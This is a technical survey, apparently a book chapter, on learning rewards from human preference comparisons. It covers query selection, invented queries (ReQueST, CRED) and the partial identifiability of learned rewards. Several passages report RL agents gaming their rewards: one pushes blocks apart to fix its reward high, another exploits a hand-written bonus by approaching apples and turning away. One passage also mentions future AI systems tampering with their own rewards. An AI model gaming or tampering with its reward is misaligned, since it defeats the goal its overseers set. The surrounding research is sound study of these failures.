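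This remedy works only for situations that the agent reaches while someone is still judging, so it is unavailable when the agent learns offline, from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. In *OPRIDE* (2026), 15 people with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs of recordings for every Atari task. The program chose the pairs in stages, so later questions could depend on earlier answers. It also adjusted the discount factor according to how uncertain its estimates were, to limit the harm from errors in the learned reward. These tasks were standard games, but for a novel objective, the recordings would have to contain something that resembles it. Recordings of hopping robots, for example, may not include even a half-flip for people to prefer.

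### Getting more from each comparison

By 2017 human time was already fairly cheap in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further. In a post on the same work, DeepMind took the opposite view, that several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips were still too many for real-world problems. Later researchers have mostly agreed with the post. A surgeon's judgements cost more than a contractor's, and a person who wants to try out several goals won't spend hours labelling clips for each.

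*PEBBLE* (2021) made it practical to use off-policy learning with a moving reward. Whenever the reward model changes, the program goes through the replay buffer and gives every stored step a new reward from the latest model. Old experience then remains useful, and the agent learns faster from the same number of answers. *PEBBLE* also has a warm-up phase before anyone judges anything. The agent earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, roughly

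$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state in its memory. The first clips people see then show a variety of movements instead of near-identical twitching, so the first answers carry more information.

Several methods built on this one. SURF adds training data by altering clips and letting the model label some pairs, RUNE sends the agent towards states where the ensemble disagrees, and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) takes the agent's performance into account when updating the reward. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) compared all three with their own method, REED, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. REED gives the reward model a second task, predicting the network's internal representation of the next state from the current state and action. This task needs no human answers, so the model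 can train on every step the agent has ever taken. The human comparisons are then needed only to train a simple final layer on features that already reflect what actions lead to.

The table shows the reward each method earned during training as a fraction of the reward earned by an agent trained on the true reward. Results are averaged over ten runs with a simulated judge that made no mistakes. REED has two versions, which use different prediction losses.

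| Task | Comparisons | *PEBBLE* | REED (distillation) | REED (contrastive) | Best of SURF, RUNE and MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Cheetah running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
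| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 | 0.25 |

On average, the distillation version of REED with 50 labels beats *PEBBLE* with 500 on four-legged walking, but falls somewhat short on two-legged walking and well short on running. The improvement over *PEBBLE* with the same 50 labels is large on all three tasks. These results support a weaker version of Metcalf and colleagues' claim that REED does as well on these tasks with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. The two object-handling tasks still took thousands of labels, and one version of REED failed completely on both. Every task here has a built-in reward, so the figures measure how few comparisons it takes to recover a known goal.

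The number of comparisons can also understate the work a method requires. *UBP2* (2026) points out that some efficient methods start from a reward model trained on similar tasks, a dataset of earlier behaviour or a set of human demonstrations. A person with a truly new goal may have none of these. *UBP2* instead learns both its reward and its model of the environment's dynamics from scratch, and uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore.

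### New goals since 2025

Researchers working with human judges have recently returned to goals like the backflip. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the same kinds of simulated robot as the 2017 paper. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a drone in simulation and then flew a real one. *LEMUR* (2026) describes training with two human teachers who wanted different things from the same robot.

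| Behaviour | Human preferences | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: repeated backflips | 900 | under an hour | Christiano and colleagues |
| Hopper: double backflip | 1,032 | 34 minutes | Kompatscher and colleagues |
| Walker: the splits | 616 | 40 minutes | Kompatscher and colleagues |
| Half-Cheetah: standing up and sitting | 601 | about 35 minutes | Kompatscher and colleagues |
| Half-Cheetah: a fast gait and a calm gait | 200 for each | under 30 minutes each | *LEMUR* |
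| Drone: continuous vertical loops | 1,000 | 4 hours 43 minutes, including training | Merk and colleagues |

Kompatscher and colleagues collected more preferences per minute by having people compare groups of clips. Their program sorts the agent's recent behaviour into a tree of similar clips. The user picks two branches, removes any clip that doesn't belong and chooses the better group. If the larger group has eight clips, one choice produces eight pairs for the reward model. The 1,032 preferences used for the double backflip therefore came from far fewer human decisions. The researchers first tried using every possible pair between the two groups, but the resulting agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

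They also tested the interface with simulated users on six standard tasks. With it, agents scored 69% higher on a normalised scale than with one-pair-at-a-time comparison. Part of this gain came from having more preferences, as simulated users gave an average of 690 with the new interface and 400 with single pairs. When a program chose the groups and both methods used the same number of preferences, group comparison did worse than single pairs. The simulated users who chose their own groups also had an advantage over real people, because they used the clips' true rewards to choose.

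The two gaits in *LEMUR* are a milder case of a new goal. One teacher wanted fast forward movement and got long, bounding strides. The other wanted calm movement with little effort and got a low crouch that covered less ground. These aims are closer to the benchmark's own hidden rewards than the splits are. More unusually, one training run on both teachers' answers produced a set of policies, including one that balanced the two aims. As in 2017, the authors were the teachers, and *LEMUR* presents the experiment as a demonstration of feasibility.

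The drone allows a more direct comparison between judging a goal and writing it down. For the loop, Merk and colleagues used a hand-written reward that favoured speed along a circle and penalised sideways drift and jerky commands. The person who wrote it then judged 1,000 pairs of clips. Excluding ties, the person's choices agreed with the formula in only 60.7% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues take this as evidence that the formula misses things an observer cares about, such as smoothness and timing. Some of the disagreement could also be ordinary inconsistency, but with a single judge they could not tell how much.

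The agent trained on those judgements learned the loop anyway, and the real drone, which weighs 220 grams, flew it without further training. The team then used the same settings to teach a vertical figure of eight from human preferences alone, with no formula, and the real drone flew that too. Merk and colleagues suggest that people without expertise could specify new manoeuvres this way, but the person who judged the loop had also designed the hand-written reward.

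Their method also pays the agent for uncertainty, an idea it takes from RUNE. At each step the agent receives the ensemble's average reward plus a random bonus, which tends to be larger where the networks disagree more:

$$r_t = \bar r_t + |X_t|, \qquad X_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2)$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average and $\sigma_t$ is the spread of the networks' predictions. The bonus draws the agent towards behaviour that the reward model can't yet score reliably, which is also where early-stopped training goes wrong. This is useful while a person is judging, because unfamiliar manoeuvres soon appear in the clips. Without a judge, the bonus would still reward such behaviour, but no new judgements would correct the model's scores.

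With simulated judges, the full method reached 88% of the hand-written reward's score on the loop, compared with 55% for a standard preference method. These figures are averages of three runs that varied enormously. The bonus helped only when the method also reset the worst network in the ensemble before each round of training. Without the reset, adding the bonus nearly halved the score.

Merk and colleagues note that people judging drone flights can see the shape of the path but not the drone's rotation commands or energy use, and that the camera angle affects even how the shape looks. Judges would therefore choose a loop that looks smooth even if it strains the motors, and collecting more comparisons won't fix this.

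## Choosing what to ask beyond what the agent has done

A person who judges clips of an agent sees only the situations the agent gets into, even if they keep judging throughout training. Some situations never come up, and others are ones nobody wants the agent to try. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of a robot driving into a ditch and an agent writing an embarrassing email to its user's boss. If people can judge such behaviour only after it happens, their feedback comes too late to prevent the harm. Researchers have responded by choosing more carefully among the clips they have and, more ambitiously, by inventing behaviour for people to judge.

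### Asking where the networks disagree

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of clips by how much the three networks in their ensemble disagreed. Suppose the networks put the probability that a person will prefer the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 for another. The variance is about 0.107 for the first pair and zero for the second, so the program shows the person the first. Whichever clip the person picks, one network's prediction will have been badly wrong, and training will correct it. An answer to the second pair would most likely match what all three networks already predict.

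The networks can agree that a choice is close because the clips are about equally good. If all three gave 0.5, they would be predicting that the person was equally likely to choose either clip, but the variance would again be zero.

Other versions of the rule differ in detail. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), each network votes for one clip in a pair. If a share $p$ votes for the left one, the variance is $p(1-p)$. With three networks the variance can only be 0 or 2/9, so ranking the disputed pairs requires a larger ensemble. The method picks its questions from a fixed collection of recordings and needs no new behaviour. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) scores disagreement from 0, when the ensemble agrees, to 1, when it splits evenly. The program skips any pair that scores below a set threshold, so the person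 answers fewer questions that would add little information.

The evidence that choosing questions by disagreement helps is mixed. Random selection beat it in some of the 2017 tasks, and Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and would ideally have chosen questions by the expected value of the information in the answer. Three networks may also disagree most about odd clips that have little to do with the task. But *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used disagreement in all its experiments because it reliably led to better policies than the alternatives.

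All these rules choose among existing clips, so they can't produce a question about a state that appears in none of them. The networks' predictions may agree about such a state, because there is no data there to show that any of them is wrong. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) uses a program that picks a new starting state and generates two runs from it, one with the controller learned so far and one with an alternative, so the person compares two responses to the same situation. The program must be able to put the system into the state it picks, which Christiano and colleagues did not assume.

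### A question that ordinary experience never raises

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use the trolley problem to show why the choice of situations matters. A train conductor can stay on the current track or switch to another, and there may be people on either. One possible user, a consequentialist, wants as few people as possible to come to harm. Another, a deontologist, will not steer the train into anyone. With some made-up numbers, their judgements look like this:

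| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Stay | Stay |
| 2 | 0 | Switch | Switch |
| 1 | 3 | Stay | Stay |
| 3 | 1 | Switch | Stay |

If the training environment contains only situations like those in the first three rows, the labels will fit both users equally well, no matter how many are collected. A single label for the last row would distinguish the users, but the agent may never encounter that situation, so the program has to construct it to get the label.

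### How ReQueST invents its questions

Reddy and colleagues' method is called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It begins by learning a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, which in their experiments came mostly from random actions. The model estimates how likely each starting state is and what each action leads to. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of a whole stretch of behaviour $\tau$, a sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$:

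$$p(\tau)\propto p(s_0)\;p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\;p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\cdots p(s_T\mid s_{T-1},a_{T-1})$$

The program then uses this model to invent behaviour, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of four networks learns to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed value, and the reward for a step is the average of these values, weighted by the labels' predicted probabilities. In the navigation task, good was worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10. A step with a 20% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe scores $0.2 - 1.0 = -0.8$, so a small risk can outweigh a larger chance of benefit.

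Ideally, the program would ask the questions that would most improve the final agent. Reddy and colleagues couldn't calculate which questions those were, partly because that depends on where the agent will eventually work, which the program doesn't know. They used four simpler objectives instead, and in each round the program invents one piece of behaviour for each objective.

| The program looks for behaviour with | Purpose | Result in a car-racing game |
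|---|---|---|
| The most disagreement in the ensemble | To get labels that are likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| The highest predicted reward | To expose reward hacking | The car follows the road round a bend |
| The lowest predicted reward | To collect examples of unsafe states | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
| The greatest distance from behaviour already labelled | To cover more situations, especially early on, when disagreement is a poor guide | The car stands still |

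For disagreement, the program measures how far each network's label probabilities $p_i$ are from the ensemble's average $\bar p$. At step $t$, the average distance over the $m$ networks is

$$d_t=\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,\bar p)+\cdots+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}{m}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The score for a stretch of behaviour is the average of $d_t$ over its steps.

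Left to itself, a search for extreme behaviour can produce nonsense, such as images that no one can interpret. The program therefore adds a realism term to whichever objective $J$ it is using:

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_\tau\; J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Suppose one candidate scores 5 on the objective but is far-fetched, with a log-likelihood of −20, while another scores 3 with a log-likelihood of −2. The far-fetched one wins 5 to 3 at $\lambda=0$ but loses 2.6 to 1 at $\lambda=0.2$. Reddy and colleagues write $\lambda=\infty$ for the strictest setting, in which each state must be the one the environment model predicts from the previous state and action.

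After each round, the reward networks train on all the labels so far. The user stops when the behaviour with the highest predicted reward looks good, the behaviour with the lowest looks bad, and a person would also find the remaining uncertain cases ambiguous. The agent acts only after this, using model predictive control. It predicts the results of possible action sequences with the environment model, scores them with the reward model, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again.

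### A trap the agent had never visited

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, which answered every question correctly. They mainly compared it with a method, adapted from the 2017 work, that asks only about behaviour an agent has carried out in the training environment. Another baseline acted at random in that environment.

The navigation task takes place on a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. In training the agent starts at the lower left, so it reaches the goal without going near the trap. In the test it starts at the upper right and has to get round the trap. The baselines never reached the goal from there. They recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent stopped falling into the trap. Leike and Reddy's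 chart puts its success rate at roughly 60 to 80%, so in the remaining runs the agent apparently reached neither the trap nor the goal.

The invented questions also corrected an error before the agent could act on it. The initial demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The first behaviours with high predicted reward therefore ended in the far corner. After the simulated user labelled them neutral, later ones clustered inside the goal. The baselines included no questions about that corner, and the error remained.

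The set-up favoured ReQueST, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge by calling part of it a sanity check. They wrote the model of the agent's movement by hand. Each question showed a single jump from the start to any point on the square, although a real step could cover at most a hundredth of the square's side. A realistic question would have stayed in the starting corner, so the task required $\lambda=0$. When the researchers tested the agents from the original starting point instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Its invented questions had used up labels on places the agent didn't need to know about.

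In the handwritten-digit task, the baselines could ask only about images of the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better, but its image generator had trained on all ten digits, so it could produce the digits the baselines never saw. An intermediate $\lambda$ worked best, so some lack of realism helped here.

The car-racing game is a better test of whether the method suits more complex environments, because the agent sees images and the program has to learn how the game works. Training and test conditions were the same. ReQueST's agent scored up to about 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. The baselines rarely drove onto the grass, so their reward models had few examples of what to avoid. Dropping the search for low-reward behaviour hurt ReQueST more than dropping any other objective. Unrealistic questions did harm in this game, and $\lambda=\infty$ worked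 best. With a finite $\lambda$, even a high one, the invented scenes were incomprehensible.

ReQueST's user can label a state as unsafe without the agent going there, but the agent may still enter unsafe states during the random exploration used to learn the environment model. Reddy and colleagues reply that one environment model can serve many later tasks, so the exploration need not be repeated for each, and that recordings of careful experts could replace random exploration.

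### Human judges in a 3D arena

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) took up that suggestion and replaced the simulated user with people. Their agent sees a small first-person image of an arena with three apples, one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent "eats" an apple by moving close to it. In one version the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge.

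Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and the environment model was trained on their recordings. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching invented clips and drawing a curve over each one to show how good each moment was. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the other 200 showed behaviour that the reward model scored especially high or low. The study therefore used only two of the four objectives.

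The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard agent trained on the real reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Overall, the new method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all the falls during training were contractors' mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before. The judges had marked positions close to the edge as bad, so the reward model could learn to give low reward there without any example of a fall.

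In another version, the environment delivered the standard agent's reward through the distance between two blocks on the floor. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and barely collected any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its judges had marked touching the blocks as bad and its reward didn't depend on the distance between them.

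Human judgement supplied only part of the goal. The curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one. The researchers added a hand-written bonus for moments when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes collected this bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The researchers also chose the reward model's settings by checking how the agents did in the actual arena, which they admit wouldn't be possible in a real-world task.

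The environment model was the main bottleneck. It accounted for 94% of the human hours, and Rahtz and colleagues blame its blurry predictions for many of the agent's mistakes. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for a 15-second episode. *RENEW* (2026) uses preference labels to repair the environment model itself, actively choosing which questions to ask, and reports that 1,600 labels reduced the prediction errors of already trained models. Learning small game worlds from scratch with a simpler version of the idea took up to a million labels, all from a program with access to the right answers.

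### Changing the environment as well as the behaviour

Even the most informative behaviour may reveal little if the environment lacks the feature being asked about. If a delivery robot's map has no grass, no choice between two routes can show whether the customer minds it driving on grass. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, introduced CRED, a method that changes the map as well as choosing the routes to compare.

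CRED assumes that the reward for a route $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w^\top\Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi$ lists known features, such as the distance covered on each terrain, and $w$ says how much the user cares about each. The program keeps a probability distribution over $w$. To prepare a question, it draws several quite different sets of weights from this distribution and finds the best route for each, as if that set were the user's true preference. It then picks the pair of routes with the highest information gain:

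$$f(\xi_A,\xi_B)=H(w)-\mathbb{E}_I\big[H(w\mid I)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, and $I$ is the person's answer. The formula gives how much the answer should narrow the distribution on average. An outer search repeats the process on different maps, using earlier results to guess which map to try next, and shows the person the best pair it has found.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users. They used it to question the users in one setting, then measured how far agents using the learned weights fell short of the best possible reward in new settings.

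| How the program generated behaviour | Average shortfall, grid maps | Average shortfall, street map |
|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Following the current average estimate, as in the 2017 method | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| The same, with redesigned environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Competing preferences in a fixed environment | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED: competing preferences and redesigned environments | 0.70% | 0.01% |

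The two halves of the method beat random behaviour only when combined. Results varied a lot from case to case, and CRED's advantage was statistically significant only on the grid maps. The researchers also assumed that the program knows all the relevant features and that the user's weights are the same everywhere. The experiment therefore shows that varied questions determine the weights better, but it doesn't test whether a reward model would work on a terrain missing from its list.

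In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to a simulated moon lander and a robot arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table. They also compared CRED's search with picking environments at random. CRED usually did better, but random behaviour in random environments was competitive on the street-navigation task.

The method's main drawback is its computing time. If the program tries 20 environments and 10 sets of weights for one question, it has to find 200 best routes and score 45 pairs in each environment. This is manageable on a small street map, but for the lander, each set of weights needs its own reinforcement learning run. Tung and colleagues suggest running the searches in parallel, or training one policy that can adapt quickly to different weights.

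### Can people judge scenes that never happened?

A simulated user can answer no matter how strange the scene is, but a person has to work out what the picture shows. In Rahtz and colleagues' generated videos, apples shimmered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The judges struggled to estimate distances consistently, and the blur made this harder. A reward model's error on held-out curves poorly predicted its agent's performance.

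Judges were told to draw a zero whenever a clip was too blurry to follow. This recorded "I can't tell" as "neutral", whereas the 2017 method discarded such answers. An environment model is likely to be blurriest where it has little data, so a reward model trained this way may learn that unfamiliar and possibly dangerous places are harmless.

Invented scenes can also be easy to judge. CRED shows its routes as arrows on a clear picture of the map or table. Tung and colleagues tested this with 25 people, who answered six comparisons per task. They rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale, and the median was 6 for CRED, 5 for the method based on the 2017 work and 4.5 for random behaviour in random environments. The rewards learned with CRED were also closer to the intended ones. On the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for the random method and 0.51 for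 the 2017-style method, although CRED's lead over the random method was not statistically significant. On the street task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38 respectively.

However, the researchers told the participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so they could check the result. The study shows that people can apply a given rule to invented scenes, which is easier than working out what they themselves want in a situation they have never faced. Neither this study nor the apple experiment compared people's answers about an invented scene with their answers about the same scene in the real environment.

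Some dangers would be hard to judge even in a perfect picture. Rahtz and colleagues' judges could warn the agent away from the edge because being near it looks different from being far away. They would have no such visual cue for a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, since the cup is safe until the grip opens. Reddy and colleagues describe a similar problem in tasks with distant consequences, such as running a transit system or planning a course of drug treatment, where a user may be unable to tell from any clip whether the agent is doing well. Rahtz and colleagues expect the same difficulty with future AI systems that could tamper with their own rewards in ways people can't recognise.

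## Why judgements in one environment leave the goal open

Better questions help when a reward model has too few answers to learn from. But some doubt about the goal would remain even if a person answered every possible question about an environment, because different rewards can lead to the same answers. Statisticians call a quantity *partially identifiable* if unlimited data would narrow it down but not determine it exactly. This doubt is harmless while the agent stays in the environment where people judged it, provided that the same behaviour is best there under every reward that fits the answers. In a changed environment, the best behaviour may depend on which reward is correct, and the old answers give no reason to prefer one reward over the others.

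### When ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much doubt about the reward various kinds of data leave. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward $R$ into data. For preference comparisons, $f(R)$ is the full list of probabilities that a person with reward $R$ will prefer one piece of behaviour to another. Even with unlimited data, a perfect learner can only narrow the reward down to the group of rewards that share the same $f(R)$.

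The use that someone makes of the learned reward is another function, $g$. For example, $g(R)$ might be the set of best policies for $R$ in some environment. The data are good enough for that use if

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards. Skalse and colleagues then say that the application tolerates the ambiguity of the data. Suppose a judge never makes a mistake. Doubling all the rewards changes none of this judge's answers, so the answers leave the scale open, but doubling doesn't change the best policy either. Anyone who only wants the best policy can ignore the scale.

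The framework also implies that a larger network or a better loss function can't separate two rewards that produce the same data, because anything a program computes from $f(R)$ is at least as ambiguous as $f(R)$ itself.

### Changing a reward without changing the best policy

*Potential shaping* adds a kind of refundable deposit to the reward. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, which is zero once the episode has ended, and changes the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

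$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains a state's $\Phi$ as reward when it enters the state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole episode, these gains and losses cancel except for the $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding these rewards never changes which policies are best.

*S'-redistribution*, named after the next state $S'$, changes how the reward for an action depends on the outcome while keeping the average reward the same. If an action leads to ice or dry ground with equal probability and earns 1 either way, a redistributed reward could give 5 for ice and −3 for dry ground, which still averages 1. An outcome that never happens doesn't affect the average, so its reward can take any value.

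Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Someone who sees only how policies rank in that environment therefore cannot tell such rewards apart.

### Swapping two garden gates

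Suppose a garden robot starts at $s$. Action L takes it across a flower bed to gate $x$, and action R takes it along a gravel path to gate $y$. It then leaves through the gate, which ends the episode. The owner cares only about the flowers, so the true reward is 0 for L and 1 for R. There is no discounting.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| L, across the flower bed | 0 | 3 |
| R, along the gravel | 1 | 1 |
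| Leaving through gate $x$ | 0 | −3 |
| Leaving through gate $y$ | 0 | 0 |
| **Original garden:** L, then $x$ | 0 | 0 |
| **Original garden:** R, then $y$ | 1 | 1 |
| **Gates swapped:** L, then $y$ | 0 | 3 |
| **Gates swapped:** R, then $x$ | 1 | −2 |

In the original garden, both rewards give the same total for each episode, so no number of comparisons between whole episodes could distinguish them. An agent trained on either would take the gravel path. If someone then swaps the gates, so that L leads to $y$ and R to $x$, the owner's wishes and the learned reward stay the same, but the learned reward now favours the flower bed by 3 to −2.

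The learned reward is the true one with potential shaping, where $\Phi(x)=3$ and $\Phi$ is zero everywhere else. Shaping preserves the best policy in every environment as long as the added points depend on which states the robot enters and leaves, so shaping alone doesn't cause the failure. If the robot earned the 3 points for arriving at $x$, then after the swap it would earn them by taking R. R would total $1+3-3=1$ and L would total 0, so the robot would stay off the flowers. But this learned reward depends only on the current state and action, as in the 2017 reward model, so it gives the 3 points for taking L, which always coincided with arriving at $x$ in the original garden.

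### What comparisons of clips can settle

Clips that stop in the middle of an episode could expose the error. If each clip shows only the robot's first step, the true totals are 0 for L and 1 for R, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that the owner prefers R, while the learned reward predicts 12%. If each clip shows only the last step, the owner should be indifferent between the gates, but the learned reward predicts a 95% preference for $y$. A modest number of answers about these clips would rule out the learned reward.

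Skalse and colleagues calculated what would remain open about the goal with unlimited comparisons. The result depends on the judge's errors. In the table, an "error-prone" judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so it makes more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones.

| Behaviour compared | Judge | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of any length, from any state | Error-prone | Rewards for steps that are impossible in the environment |
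| Whole episodes | Error-prone | Potential shaping with equal $\Phi$ in all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Stretches of any length, from any state | Never wrong | Scale and rewards for impossible steps, plus in some environments any change that preserves the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero |
| Whole episodes | Never wrong | At least scale, potential shaping with equal $\Phi$ in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |

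A judge who sometimes makes mistakes gives more information than one who never does. If the judge prefers one clip 73% of the time, the formula implies that its total is higher by 1, while a judge who always prefers it reveals only that its total is higher. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. A judge who never errs prefers winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing, whatever the prize. These preferences therefore don't show whether the agent should take the gamble, which is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9.

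The same can happen without any chance involved. Suppose an agent can either crash, for a penalty of 3, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if the penalty for each step is 1, but worse if it is 2, because the total is then 4. A judge who never errs but sees only one step at a time will prefer each detour step to the crash in both cases, so the agent can't learn from these judgements which route is better. Having the judge compare two-step clips would settle this case, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar one for any fixed clip length.

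The best result in the table, which leaves only impossible steps open, requires very strong assumptions. The proof compares a single step with an empty clip, whose total reward is zero, and calculates the step's reward from the resulting probability. Nobody can judge an empty clip, and comparisons of equally long clips leave the zero point open, as they did in 2017. This is dangerous when episodes can end early. Knox and colleagues report that in grid worlds with such endings, reward models based on summed rewards performed catastrophically with both human and simulated judges unless the researchers added a stopgap. Real errors are also unlikely to follow the formula closely enough for anyone to calculate exact reward differences from them.

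### People may judge where a clip is heading

All these results assume that a person scores a clip by adding up the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. They imagine one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

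They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total that the best policy would earn from state $s$ onwards. In a task that costs 1 per step, every two-step clip has a sum of −2. A clip that heads straight for the goal has a regret of 0. A clip that heads directly away has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

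Knox and colleagues tested the two models on choices collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. People compared clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid with roads, coins, roadblocks and sheep. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and rewards learned with the regret model led to policies closer to what people wanted. The evidence comes from a single, predictable grid world. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible for something like a drone manoeuvre they have never flown.

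For a single step, regret with the sign reversed is the *optimal advantage*,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total the agent would earn by taking action $a$ and then behaving as well as possible. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and all others are negative. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that if people judge by regret and a program fits the usual summed-reward formula, the resulting "reward" is really an estimate of this advantage. It combines what the person wants with the best way of getting it in that particular environment.

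Suppose the garden's owner now cares about the gate instead of the flowers, so the true reward is 1 for leaving through $y$ and 0 for everything else. In the original garden, L has an advantage of −1 and R has an advantage of 0. Leaving through either gate has an advantage of 0, because the robot has no choice left to make. The advantages of L and R depend on R leading to $y$. If someone swaps the gates, an agent trained on the original advantages still takes R, which now leads to the wrong gate.

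Mid-episode clips don't expose this error. A person who judges by regret answers every question about a clip as the optimal advantage predicts, and the optimal advantage is the true reward with potential shaping, using $\Phi=V^*$. Cutting an episode into clips therefore removes the ambiguity about shaping only if people ignore what happens after the clip. Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to ignore it, and Knox and colleagues suspect that training or interface design can shift how people judge. A follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), pursues this idea. It also explains that summed reward remains attractive despite its poorer fit because learning a reward with it is simpler and much research already builds on it.

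In the original environment, mistaking advantage for reward does little damage and can even help. The best policies stay the same, and the agent learns faster because the score for each step already shows which action is best. In the 2023 experiments by Knox and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the learned advantage than when trained on the true reward. This may partly explain why some of the 2017 robots did slightly better with a learned reward than with the real one.

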